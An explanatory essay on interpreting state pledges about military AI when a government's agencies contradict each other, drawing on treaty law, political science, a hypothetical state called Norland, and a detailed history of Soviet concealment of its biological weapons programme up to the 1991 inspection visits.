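# How to read AI safety pledges when one government's agencies say different things

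## Who can make a promise for a state, and why its agencies may disagree

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that President Donald Trump and China's President Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent commands no troops and is not his country's chief diplomat. Eight days later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. An observer has to judge whether the two armed forces will now behave any differently.

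A pledge here means any promise a state makes about AI, whether in a treaty, a joint statement by leaders, or a declaration by one government alone. Leaders and diplomats usually make the pledges, but the people who would have to keep them often work in the military and security organs, meaning the armed forces, the defence ministry, the intelligence and internal security services, and the weapons industry that these direct. A divergence occurs when two organs of one state say or do different things about the same matter. Its cause can be anything from a difference in vocabulary to a secret weapons programme. International lawyers have worked out who can commit a state and who can put it in breach. Political scientists have studied why governments contradict themselves and which statements to believe, but their answers are not fully consistent with the lawyers'.

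### Who can commit a state

The basic rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 7, the head of state, the head of government and the foreign minister can perform every act needed to conclude a treaty simply because of their office. Ambassadors can only adopt the text of a treaty between their own state and the one that receives them. Almost anyone else needs "full powers", a document naming them as the state's representative, unless the circumstances show that the states concerned meant to do without one. If someone without authority performs one of these acts, it has no legal effect until the state confirms it (Article 8). A general, a defence minister or a treasury secretary therefore has no inherent power to bind the state by treaty.

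The United States signed the convention in 1970 but never ratified it. That matters little for the rule about the three offices, because the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has called the rule well established in international law.

A state can also bind itself by its own declaration, even a spoken one. The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) set out when this happens; the commission is a UN body of lawyers that writes down and develops international law. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can make such a declaration by virtue of their office. Others may do so within their own field, and the commission cites a 2006 judgment in which the International Court of Justice accepted that this could include ministers with technical portfolios. A US Treasury Secretary might therefore be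 able to bind the country on a financial matter, but military AI is much harder to place within a treasury's field. Bessent, though, was reporting a promise that he attributed to two heads of state, either of whom could have bound his own country.

The test of a declaration's content is harder to meet. A declaration creates an obligation only if its terms are clear and specific, and if there is doubt, the narrower reading applies (Principle 7). A pledge that humans "should always be involved" in a decision does not specify which humans, when, or with what power to stop it.

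The best-known case of a binding declaration involves a defence ministry. In 1974, while the International Court of Justice was hearing complaints by Australia and New Zealand about French nuclear tests in the atmosphere, French officials said in a series of statements that the tests would stop. These included a communiqué from the president's office, a diplomatic note, remarks at a press conference and a speech at the UN General Assembly. The last statement came from the defence minister, on 11 October. The Court held that the statements, read together, committed France. The International Law Commission concluded that a series of declarations to the same effect can bind a state even if none of them would have done so alone. The defence minister had said the same thing as the president, which is relevant to anyone weighing a promise about weapons.

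Disagreement among its own agencies rarely frees a state from a treaty. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from using its internal law to justify not performing a treaty. A state can disown a consent given in breach of its own rules on who may conclude treaties only if the breach was obvious to any state acting in good faith and the rule was of fundamental importance (Article 46). If a negotiator ignored a limit on his authority, the consent stands unless the state had told the other side about the limit beforehand (Article 47). So a president's consent to a treaty giving up a weapon stands even if the general staff objected in writing. In 1952, Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note on sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. Colombia later set the note aside in its domestic law, on the ground that the minister had lacked the authority to write it, but it never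 contested the commitment internationally.

### Any organ can break the promise

Few officials can make a promise that binds a state, but almost any official can cause the state to break one. The International Law Commission adopted the rules on this point in August 2001, in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001). Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. Article 7 extends this to an organ that exceeds its authority or disobeys its instructions, provided it acts in its official capacity. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them. But the International Court of Justice has described the rule in Article 4 as customary, which means that it binds states without their signature.

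The reasoning is in the commentary that the United Nations publishes with the articles. A state may organize its ministries as it likes, and many of them have their own accounts and legal personality under domestic law, but the state cannot avoid responsibility "by a mere process of internal subdivision". An organ's act remains the state's even when other organs disown it. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national and, when they failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. The commission that heard the claim held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that their rank gave them.

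Spain's government argued in 1898 that without this rule, there would in most cases be no way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. Anyone watching a secretive army has the same difficulty. The law removes this difficulty by making orders irrelevant to who must answer for the act. Article 91 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions explicitly makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of persons who form part of its armed forces, and the International Law Commission (2001) read this as clearly covering acts against orders.

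A weapons firm's conduct is less certain to count as the state's, because state ownership alone is not enough. The firm must be exercising public powers, or the state must be using its control to bring about a particular result. A government that exports through a firm it owns therefore keeps some room to deny involvement.

Under Article 2, a state commits a legal wrong only when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Many AI pledges are political statements that governments never meant as law, so an army that ignores one may commit no legal wrong. Even for a binding treaty, the rules only determine who is responsible after a breach and don't help predict whether one will happen.

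### Governments from the inside

Most people explain foreign affairs much as lawyers do, by treating a country as a single person with purposes. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) calls this approach Model I and proposes two alternatives. In Model II, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations, each with its own routines, budget and concerns, and what looks like a national decision is mostly the output of those routines. In Model III, the outcome results from bargaining among officials who have different goals and unequal power. Allison compares the models by imagining someone who watches a chess game on a screen and can't see who is moving the pieces. At first the observer will assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, he may start to suspect that several semi-independent organisations are each moving their own pieces by a fixed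 routine, or that a group of players is bargaining over every move.

In one of the paper's examples, the Soviet Union of the 1960s was building a defence against ballistic missiles while it appeared to be seeking détente, a relaxation of tension, with the United States. The American president called this a paradox, which it is if a single mind chose both policies. Allison suggested instead that the PVO, the Soviet air defence organisation, kept building because it had the priorities and the budget to do so. He added that talks on limiting missile defences could succeed only if Soviet leaders interfered in the PVO's business. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences, although it let the Soviet Union keep the system around Moscow.

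Allison argues that leaders can disturb a large organisation much more easily than they can control it. He quotes Franklin Roosevelt's complaint that changing anything in the US Navy was like punching a feather bed until you are exhausted and finding it unchanged. The delay in finding the Soviet missiles in Cuba is another example, and it shows that a government can work against itself without anyone lying. A committee decided on 4 October 1962 to send a U-2 spy plane over the west of the island, but the flight that photographed the missiles did not take place until 14 October. During those ten days the State Department pressed for less risky methods, while the Air Force and the CIA fought over whose pilots should fly.

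Allison argues that the best guide to what a state will do tomorrow is what its organisations are doing today. If a pledge requires an army to stop something it already does, or has trained and budgeted for, delay and resistance are likely even when the leader is sincere. A pledge not to do something the army never planned to do is easy to keep, and keeping it proves little about the state's good faith.

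Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. An earlier objection by the political scientist Stephen Krasner bears more directly on pledges. He argued in 1972 that blaming the bureaucracy excuses leaders, because presidents choose the heads of their agencies and decide which disputes deserve their attention. That seems right about matters a leader cares about, and the 1972 treaty is some evidence for it. Allison conceded that his organisational model needs detailed knowledge of the particular agencies, and that few such studies existed. There are even fewer studies of secretive armies. His work is a good reason to regard divergence between agencies as ordinary, but a poor reason to assume, without evidence about the agency concerned, that the leader knew nothing or could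 do nothing.

### Signals, indices and costs

If agencies of one state disagree, an observer needs a way to rank what they say and do. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, and a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest person. An index is a statement or act that carries some evidence in itself, because observers believe it is tied to what the actor can do or wants to do. A job applicant who writes "fluent Portuguese" on a form has sent a signal. If the interviewer then switches to Portuguese, the applicant's reply is an index. Jervis also warned that indices can mislead, since a deceiver who knows what observers watch for may produce it deliberately.

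Economists call a statement cheap talk when it places the same burden on the speaker whether it is true or false. Such a statement is weak evidence by itself. It can still be useful when the speaker has no reason to mislead, as when two friends arrange where to meet for lunch. Two nuclear powers that both dread an accidental launch are in a partly similar position, but they are also rivals, and each would gain by secretly keeping a weapon that the other gave up. A costly signal is one that a state would find hard to send if it did not mean to keep its promise.

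*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, a 1997 article by the political scientist James Fearon, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader who ties his hands arranges to suffer a loss later, but only if he goes back on his word. A couple who send out two hundred wedding invitations tie their hands in this way, because cancelling would be mortifying. A leader who sinks costs takes the loss now, whatever happens next. For example, a landlord can infer that a cook who installs an expensive kitchen in rented premises means to stay. Fearon was writing about threats, and in his model leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they run a higher risk of war because neither side can then easily back down. Promises of restraint can work in a similar way. A government ties its hands when it writes a pledge into domestic law or admits inspectors who would report a breach, and it sinks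 costs when it demolishes a factory.

In a 2011 study of a series of crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found that leaders mostly avoid threats so explicit that they could not back down. Vague wording in a pledge may also be meant to let a government back out, so observers should be slow to treat a broadly worded promise as a firm commitment.

Combining this with Allison's picture raises the question of who would be hurt by breaking a pledge, which signalling theory tends to hide because it treats the state as a single actor. Suppose that breaking a pledge would embarrass the foreign ministry but leave the army's budget and promotions untouched. The diplomats would then have a reason to keep the pledge, but the army, which would be the one to break it, would have little to lose. Indices need the same care. A contract for ten thousand attack drones is good evidence of what the army intends,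 but weaker evidence of what the leadership will eventually permit.

Military statements are not necessarily more candid than diplomatic ones. A published doctrine may also be meant to frighten an enemy or impress a budget committee. An observer who believes the general because the general sounds harsher than the diplomat is still relying on a statement that is easy to make whether or not it is true.

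### Four kinds of divergence

An invented state, Norland, helps to show why the same contradiction can call for different conclusions. Its foreign minister has pledged at the United Nations that no Norland weapon will kill anyone unless a human has approved the attack.

Norland's navy then buys gun turrets that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor. The pledge was about killing people, and the turrets fire at missiles, so the agencies are talking about different things, although journalists report a broken promise. An observer has no reason to think the minister less honest, but should lower their estimate of how much was promised. It would help to ask Norland for a written answer on which systems the pledge covers. If Norland refuses, it becomes less likely that the agencies were only talking about different things.

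Suppose the head of Norland's air force tells a parliamentary budget committee that its new drones will out-think any enemy's, while the foreign minister continues to speak of restraint in Geneva. Both are describing the same drone, whose software proposes targets and whose pilot approves each strike, but each emphasizes the part that suits the audience. Neither speech is much evidence of policy, because each speaker would have said something similar whatever the policy was. The operators' training manual would be better evidence, because it was written for neither audience. So would an admission that hurts the speaker, such as the air force chief telling the committee that pilot approval slows the drones down.

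Agencies may also have a real dispute. Norland's army argues that enemy jamming will cut the link between pilot and drone, and it wants authority to let the drones continue alone. The foreign ministry objects, and the prime minister has not decided. The pledge is sincere and may still fail. Whether it lasts will depend on who controls the money, who influences the prime minister, and what the army would lose if it were overruled. Outsiders can also affect the outcome. A rival that responds to the pledge with restraint of its own gives Norland's diplomats an argument for keeping it, while one that dismisses the pledge as a lie helps the army. It would be reasonable to trust such a promise for the next year but doubt that it will last ten.

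The most serious case is concealment. For example, an army institute might build a drone that chooses and kills its own targets, and record the spending as crop-monitoring research. The diplomats may know nothing about it. If so, they will sincerely deny the programme, just as they would if it did not exist, so their denial is not evidence either way. The institute also tries to hide anything that would contradict them, so a lack of visible disagreement between agencies should not reassure anyone. Evidence has to come from sources the institute does not control, such as satellites, defectors or inspectors. Such evidence deserves far more weight than a general's boast, because the institute was trying to keep it hidden. Showing it privately to the diplomats may even help, since it gives them reason to demand answers at home.

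If the diplomats are complicit, that approach warns the institute. Their denials are no better as evidence than those of diplomats who don't know what the institute is doing, and everything else they say becomes less reliable too. But they may give themselves away in the negotiations, because they have a motive to keep a particular site off an inspection list or to insist on an odd exemption for agricultural research. A pattern of such demands is an imperfect index of what they know, since an ignorant delegation may be reading out instructions drafted by someone who does know. Norland is legally responsible for the institute whether or not its diplomats know, but the distinction matters a good deal to an observer deciding what to believe and whom to approach.

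## The Soviet biological weapons programme and what Soviet diplomats knew, 1971 to 1990

The Soviet Union did on a vast scale what Norland's army institute did with one drone. Soviet diplomats negotiated a ban on biological weapons in 1971 and signed it in 1972. Around the same time, Soviet leaders approved a much larger programme to make such weapons, and their government denied its existence for the next twenty years. Historians can read some of what Soviet officials wrote to one another about the denials because Vitaly Katayev, a former rocket designer on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, kept thousands of pages of official papers. The American journalist David Hoffman obtained them and published translations of the most important ones in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). Readers can use these translations to test the common view that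 the army deceived the diplomats, who then misled the world in good faith.

### What the convention bans and what it lacks

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), each party pledges never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The article also covers weapons and equipment for delivering them. Article II gave the parties nine months to destroy or convert what they had, and Article IV requires each party to prevent the banned work anywhere under its control.

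Whether an activity is legal therefore depends largely on its purpose. Vaccine factories and weapons factories both grow dangerous bacteria in large fermenters. A satellite photograph will not show which kind of factory it is, and even a visitor inside may need to see production records and ask why the plant is so big. Article I does not mention research, and the convention set up no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

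Britain had proposed a stricter treaty, submitting its draft on 10 July 1969, according to the US State Department's history of the talks. Moscow at first insisted that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, but it gave way on 30 March 1971. On 5 August, the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical texts. These left out the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site compliance checks, as the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg told the US Congress in written testimony (Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty that December, partly because it considered the international controls inadequate.

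The lack of inspections was not by itself a sign of Soviet bad faith, because American negotiators accepted the same text and President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological warfare in November 1969. A government could easily sign such a treaty whether or not it meant to keep making these weapons, so a signature was weak evidence of its intentions. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it announced that it possessed no biological weapons, according to lecture slides from CISSM, Leitenberg's research centre at the University of Maryland. The announcement was also weak evidence, since nobody had the right to check it.

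### A larger programme in the year of the treaty

The Red Army had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, and Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, nearly revealed it in a speech in February 1938. He affirmed that the Soviet Union still adhered to its treaty against gas and germ warfare, but added that it was "fully prepared" to use both against an enemy who did so first. The Kremlin's civilian leaders thought this a gross indiscretion, because Soviet propaganda attributed such weapons only to ruthless capitalist states (Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). An observer would have learned more from Voroshilov's speech than from the propaganda.

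By the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. Soviet biology had not recovered from the influence of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who had opposed genetics with Stalin's support, and many senior officers thought nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary. Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the programme with Leitenberg, credits its revival mainly to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He saw that Western laboratories were learning to move genes between organisms, feared that Soviet science would fall far behind, and probably concluded that only a military purpose would bring in money fast enough. Former weapons scientists attribute to him the remark that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas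 allows that the quotation may be apocryphal.

Ovchinnikov's military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the army's biological work since the 1950s and had to defend it against colleagues who wanted it closed. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov prevailed in 1971, when a top secret edict gave priority to the military use of modern biotechnology and ordered the creation of a new organisation, Biopreparat. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of the expansion to the very end of that year, within weeks of the UN vote on the treaty.

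Soviet leaders knew about the biological weapons programme and supported it. Leonid Brezhnev, the party's general secretary, left most military questions to the Defence Ministry, but Zilinskas argues that his known support for biotechnology mattered. In 1971 Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would take Western credits and technology for a while and continue its massive military programmes. Leitenberg says more directly that the Central Committee approved the programme's expansion under Brezhnev's leadership. Agencies did push for what suited them, but this case differs from Allison's example of Soviet air defence because the leaders themselves chose to have both the treaty and the weapons.

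The evidence for this is second-hand. The decision papers remain classified, and no officer who ran the programme has admitted its purpose. Most of what historians know comes from scientists who worked for Biopreparat and lacked clearance to see those papers. One of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, described a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov made his case to the Central Committee, but knew its contents only from friends. American agencies had fed Moscow false reports of a secret US programme until mid-1971. After interviewing former officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that these reports had not affected the decision.

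### The civilian disguise

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a large test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The 15th Directorate of the General Staff ran the military part, with institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. The Ministry of Agriculture worked on diseases of livestock and crops. The Ministry of Health contributed laboratories, and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, did much of the genetic engineering research. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons from factory construction to the finished product, supervised the whole programme.

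In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head and defected in 1992, gave a longer list of participants: the three ministries, the Academy of Sciences, the Central Committee and the KGB (the Soviet security service). The Foreign Ministry is not on his list.

Much of the programme's capacity stood idle in peacetime. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year if war with the United States seemed near. One of them, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tons of anthrax in eight months (Hoffman 2011, *The Dead Hand*). By 1990 the army had tested 13 agents with the means to deliver them, but its stockpile still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified. Its bombs and aircraft sprayers could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg thinks the targets were Europe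 and China. Nobody outside the Russian military knows what the General Staff planned to do with the weapons.

CISSM describes two cover stories at Biopreparat. Under the "open legend", an institute did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. Staff with more access heard a "closed legend", under which the work was defence against enemy germs. Only a few knew that it was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared to know this. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, scoffed that only someone naive could have failed to guess. Still, thousands of people could repeat a false account without knowing that it was false. A diplomat who asked questions would probably have heard the civilian story first and, if he persisted, the defensive one.

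Officials also kept the convention from public view. Pravda, the party newspaper, reported that it had entered into force but did not print Articles I and II. Scientists at the military institutes did hear about the convention, but they were also assured that the Americans were breaking it.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In the spring of 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a production plant in Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over parts of the city and over six villages. Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention* gives a death toll of about 65 to 100. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

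Western intelligence had considerable evidence but examined it closely only after British and West German newspapers had reported the deaths. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov. None of this was conclusive, because anthrax occurs naturally in cattle and an army might help with an outbreak. But bad meat would not explain why the trucks gathered around a military compound, and defence ministers rarely travel to deal with contaminated meat.

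The Carter and Reagan administrations protested about the outbreak six or seven times, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry routinely denied wrongdoing and replied that Washington was harming the convention or destroying détente. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson began asking in 1983 to visit Sverdlovsk, and a Soviet academician refused the proposal in May 1986, according to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology*. If the meat story had been true, a visit would have done Moscow little harm and helped it a great deal. The refusal was evidence against the story, but only weak evidence, because the Soviet state closed whole cities for much lesser reasons. In October 1986 the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg still described the outbreak as one of the main obstacles to confidence in Soviet compliance (Lederberg (1986), in *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance*).

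Washington's accusations also went beyond Sverdlovsk. In a 1986 booklet, the US Defense Intelligence Agency publicly accused the Soviet Defence Ministry of funding offensive work at research institutes, and identified installations in Sverdlovsk and on Vozrozhdeniye Island. A secret interagency memorandum, which the CIA released in 2015, dealt with the use of new biotechnology to create weapons agents. American officials therefore suspected the general outline of the programme, but could not show its scale or prove its purpose.

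In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange data about their biological work every year. Soviet declarations admitted only to a defensive programme, the cover story for foreigners known as the "closed legend". When Washington asked about the Sverdlovsk site in 1988, Moscow replied in August and in December corrected the location it had given, according to a cable from the U.S. State Department (1989). Moscow also asked for a fuller list of American laboratories with defence contracts. In a companion cable, the U.S. State Department (1989) judged the Soviet answers a useful starting point for more questions about Sverdlovsk and the Soviet military's other biological work. American officials evidently still thought asking through diplomats could help.

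### The quarrel of January 1990

Soviet leaders had begun to worry about foreign inspectors some years earlier. The Katayev papers show that by November 1986 the Politburo was discussing biological weapons, which it called "special problems". CISSM links this to the negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty, which was likely to bring inspectors to Soviet plants. The Politburo planned to destroy the stockpiles and the bomb-filling lines but keep the research. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat then repeatedly obtained extensions, and Leitenberg finds that the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Biopreparat was also still promoting biological weapons. On 27 July 1989 its head, Yuri Kalinin, briefed a Politburo commission, and Katayev recorded a comparison of costs: 2,000 dollars for conventional weapons, 800 for nuclear, 60 for chemical and one for biological.

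In late October 1989 Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but Hoffman, Leitenberg and CISSM give October.) He told the British how large Biopreparat was and that it was engineering new pathogens, and Britain passed this on to the United States. President George H. W. Bush did not raise the matter when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta on 2 and 3 December. But Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal and began to prepare for questions.

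On 19 December an official drafted a note on the causes of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. It records a high-level decision to keep attributing the outbreak to natural causes, but the drafter hinted that the military compound might have been involved. The Foreign Ministry wanted to go slightly further, and on 5 January 1990 it circulated a draft Central Committee resolution to 15 people. Under this draft, which was still hardly candid eleven years after the deaths, Moscow would have told Western governments that the accident was under investigation and offered to exchange information with the Americans about it and other biological questions.

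Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected on 10 January. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound and that there should be no exchange with the Americans, because that would contradict all the Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. An exchange would have posed little risk if those claims were honest, so Yazov came close to admitting, in a memo that only colleagues would see, that it would show them to be false.

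The Foreign Ministry gave up within a day. On 11 January Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, called the passage "unfortunate ambiguous wording" and had it struck out. Katayev, who preserved the record of the dispute, took the military's side. He and another Central Committee staff member then complained that Karpov should not have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons.

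The episode resembles the sort of dispute in which Norland's foreign ministry and army disagree, except that the Soviet foreign ministry had very little influence. It could propose a resolution, but others controlled the facts and could treat the attempt to discuss them as a breach of secrecy. It is hard to know how much of the proposal came from principle and how much from fear that Pasechnik would make the old story impossible to defend. The papers do show that some diplomats wanted to change a public position that the military wanted to keep, and that no foreign government could have seen this, because the two ministries kept saying exactly the same thing abroad.

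### The protest and the letter

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest to Alexander Bessmertnykh, first deputy to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. Bessmertnykh took detailed notes as they told him that their governments had information about a large secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

Leitenberg's testimony to Congress puts this protest in mid-March, but the evidence for May is much stronger. Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry, wrote to Gorbachev about the programme on 15 May, and Shevardnadze's reply to the Americans that August refers to questions raised "in May and July". The CISSM slides also date the first protest to May, and Leitenberg's own testimony counts the Western appeals from that month, so March looks like a slip. The date matters because Shevardnadze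 had only three days after the May protest to make inquiries before he next discussed the matter with an American, whereas a March protest would have given him two months.

Lev Zaikov's letter answered a request from Gorbachev and also went to Shevardnadze. Zaikov wrote that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had "12 recipes and means for using them", where a recipe meant a germ prepared for use in a weapon. He also wrote that the United States was doing the same. Hoffman judges the letter's account of the programme very selective, and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other and to their president as well as to the world. The protest had at least forced Zaikov to give an internal account within a day, when he had not volunteered one. That supports the idea that privately showing evidence to a government's civilians can make them demand answers at home, although in this case the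 person who answered was responsible for the industry under suspicion.

Officials of the Military Industrial Commission and Biopreparat wrote the formal reply to the protest, and Alibek brought it to Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. By Alibek's account, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Alibek is the only source for the conversation, and he described it after his defection, when he had reason to make others look as guilty as himself. Still, the remark is consistent with the January papers, in which Karpov tried to raise a subject that the Central Committee staff thought he had no right to discuss.

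On 17 May Shevardnadze took the US secretary of state, James Baker, sightseeing in Zagorsk, a town with a famous monastery and the army's institute for weapons viruses. With only two interpreters in the car with them, Baker raised the biological weapons programme and handed over a short paper. Shevardnadze answered that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out."

Baker believed Shevardnadze. In an interview for the US television documentary *James Baker* (Frontline), he said Shevardnadze's word had always been good and concluded that the military and intelligence agencies must have kept him "in the dark". This is the best-known evidence that Shevardnadze was deceived. But Baker placed the conversation in late 1990 or early 1991, at least half a year too late, so his memory is a poor guide to what Shevardnadze had read by then. Zaikov had sent Shevardnadze the letter about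 the weapons two days before the conversation. On the same day, Shevardnadze joined Zaikov, Yazov, the KGB chief Vladimir Kryuchkov and others in a note on how to conduct the talks with Baker, which the CC CPSU Politburo (1990) approved on 16 May. The note concerned the talks as a whole, so it does not prove that the group discussed biological weapons, but it does show that the foreign minister was working that week with the people who knew most about them.

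Shevardnadze may not have read the letter, may have thought it described work that had already ended, or may have lied. In any case, his answer to Baker suggests he had heard about the subject before.

### "We have no biological weapons"

Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. On 27 and 30 July a group of officials met in Zaikov's office to write the reply that Shevardnadze would deliver near Lake Baikal on 1 August. The draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and the final talking points, *Biological weapons*, both survive in translation. Both make the same central claim, that no activity that would breach the convention was going on "at the present time" and that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

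By then the army had begun destroying its stockpile, so the sentence about weapons may have been partly defensible. The sentence about activity was false because advanced research had not stopped. CISSM reports that production also continued, and that officials expected it to go on until mid-1991. The phrase "at the present time" also excluded the previous eighteen years from the denial.

In the draft, the political leadership had only looked into the question of compliance. The officials changed the final text to say that the leadership had taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to ensure rigorous compliance, which suggests that someone had been breaking the treaty. Shevardnadze also offered visits to any biological facility listed in the American paper. The officials removed the draft's description of these facilities as sites that had raised suspicions of a breach. Both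 versions invited American scientists to work at the sites, and the final one added joint research on defence against biological weapons.

Moscow conceded less than it seemed to by offering visits, because the offer covered only places the Americans had already identified, and Moscow could still negotiate the terms and prepare the buildings. The value of the visits depended on what inspectors would be allowed to see. The denial itself did Moscow little harm, partly because London and Washington wanted to settle the matter quietly. They did not want to weaken Gorbachev, and even in January 1993 a British minister told Parliament that the government had no plans to publish the exchanges (Hansard (1993)). Their silence protected Gorbachev, but it also let Shevardnadze repeat a false statement without public embarrassment and left his ministry unable to use foreign outrage in its arguments with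 the army.

### Ignorance, constraint and complicity

Many Soviet diplomats probably knew nothing about the programme for most of the period. It was kept more secret than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal, and very few civilians had access to it. Urban (1993) reported in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* that Grigory Berdennikov, a diplomat who received the Western protest in May 1990 and later became Russia's deputy foreign minister, called the programme "one of the best guarded secrets of the old Soviet Union". An envoy in Geneva who denied it in 1980 may have been as sincere as Norland's diplomats, but his denial was equally weak evidence, however well his Western counterpart knew and liked him.

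The excuse of ignorance gets weaker over time for the ministry's top officials. CISSM counts only four men who knew everything in 1990: Yazov, Zaikov, Kryuchkov and Gorbachev. Shevardnadze was not among them and had to seek more information when he dealt with Baker. But Hoffman places him among the officials who knew of the concealment and took part in discussing it, which was enough to know that the denial was untrue. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze wrote that Baker might have had some doubts about his honesty because of "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and added that lying is always unproductive. He had no reason to write this if the army had simply fooled him. Because the admission damages him, it deserves more weight than Baker's good opinion of him.

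The ministry also had little freedom. It tried for a little openness in January and lost within a week, and in July it was helping to write its minister's denial in the office of the man responsible for the weapons industry. Karpov and Shevardnadze could have resigned or told the truth abroad, and neither did. Whether they were dishonest or trapped is partly a moral question, and the papers do not settle it. An observer trying to predict Soviet behaviour didn't need the answer, because a foreign ministry that knows about a weapons programme gives the same assurances whether it cannot act or doesn't care.

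What Gorbachev knew is also disputed. Leitenberg is certain from the Politburo documents that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. Hoffman is more cautious and considers Gorbachev's role before the Zaikov letter unclear. Both accept that Gorbachev had some details by 15 May 1990, yet on 8 June he told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that the country apparently had facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction". His closest aide later told Hoffman that the military had promised to close the programme and had not done so, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. Hoffman also thinks Gorbachev may have been too weak by then to confront the army, or may have been protecting his reputation abroad. If the aide was right, Gorbachev had received a false pledge from the military as well as making one himself.

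Outsiders could see very little of this. A well-informed Western official in 1990 had the satellite evidence from Sverdlovsk, the refused visits and Pasechnik's testimony, which together made a weapons programme very likely. That official could not have known that the Foreign Ministry had proposed an exchange of information, or that the defence minister had blocked it. Counting how many Soviet bodies issued the same denial would have been misleading, because the people who ran the programme had drafted it for all of them.

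Journalists were the first people inside the country to contradict the government publicly. On 22 August 1990, three weeks after Shevardnadze's denial, the weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta challenged the official account of Sverdlovsk in an article that the CIA translated. The article opened with the 1968 deaths of 6,400 sheep near an American weapons testing ground in Utah, in which the army denied involvement for eight months. Soviet officials were still negotiating the terms of the visits Shevardnadze had offered, and the first British and American team did not arrive until January 1991.

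## The visits to Soviet and Russian laboratories, 1991 to 1996

The four sites that the British and American team visited in January 1991 all belonged to Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the programme. London and Washington chose them because Pasechnik, the defector, knew them well and could describe what should be inside. The team included David Kelly, a microbiologist from Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory. He was the only person to take part in every visit, on both sides, until the visits stopped in 1994. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes them in detail. The teams' own reports remain classified, so outsiders depend heavily on Kelly's account, and he thought his hosts were lying.

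The governments first had to agree on how many sites the team would visit and for how long, who needed which vaccinations, what the visitors could record, and where each site began and ended. According to Kelly, these negotiations gave Soviet officials time to clean up the buildings and prepare a cover story for each institute.

### Four institutes in January 1991

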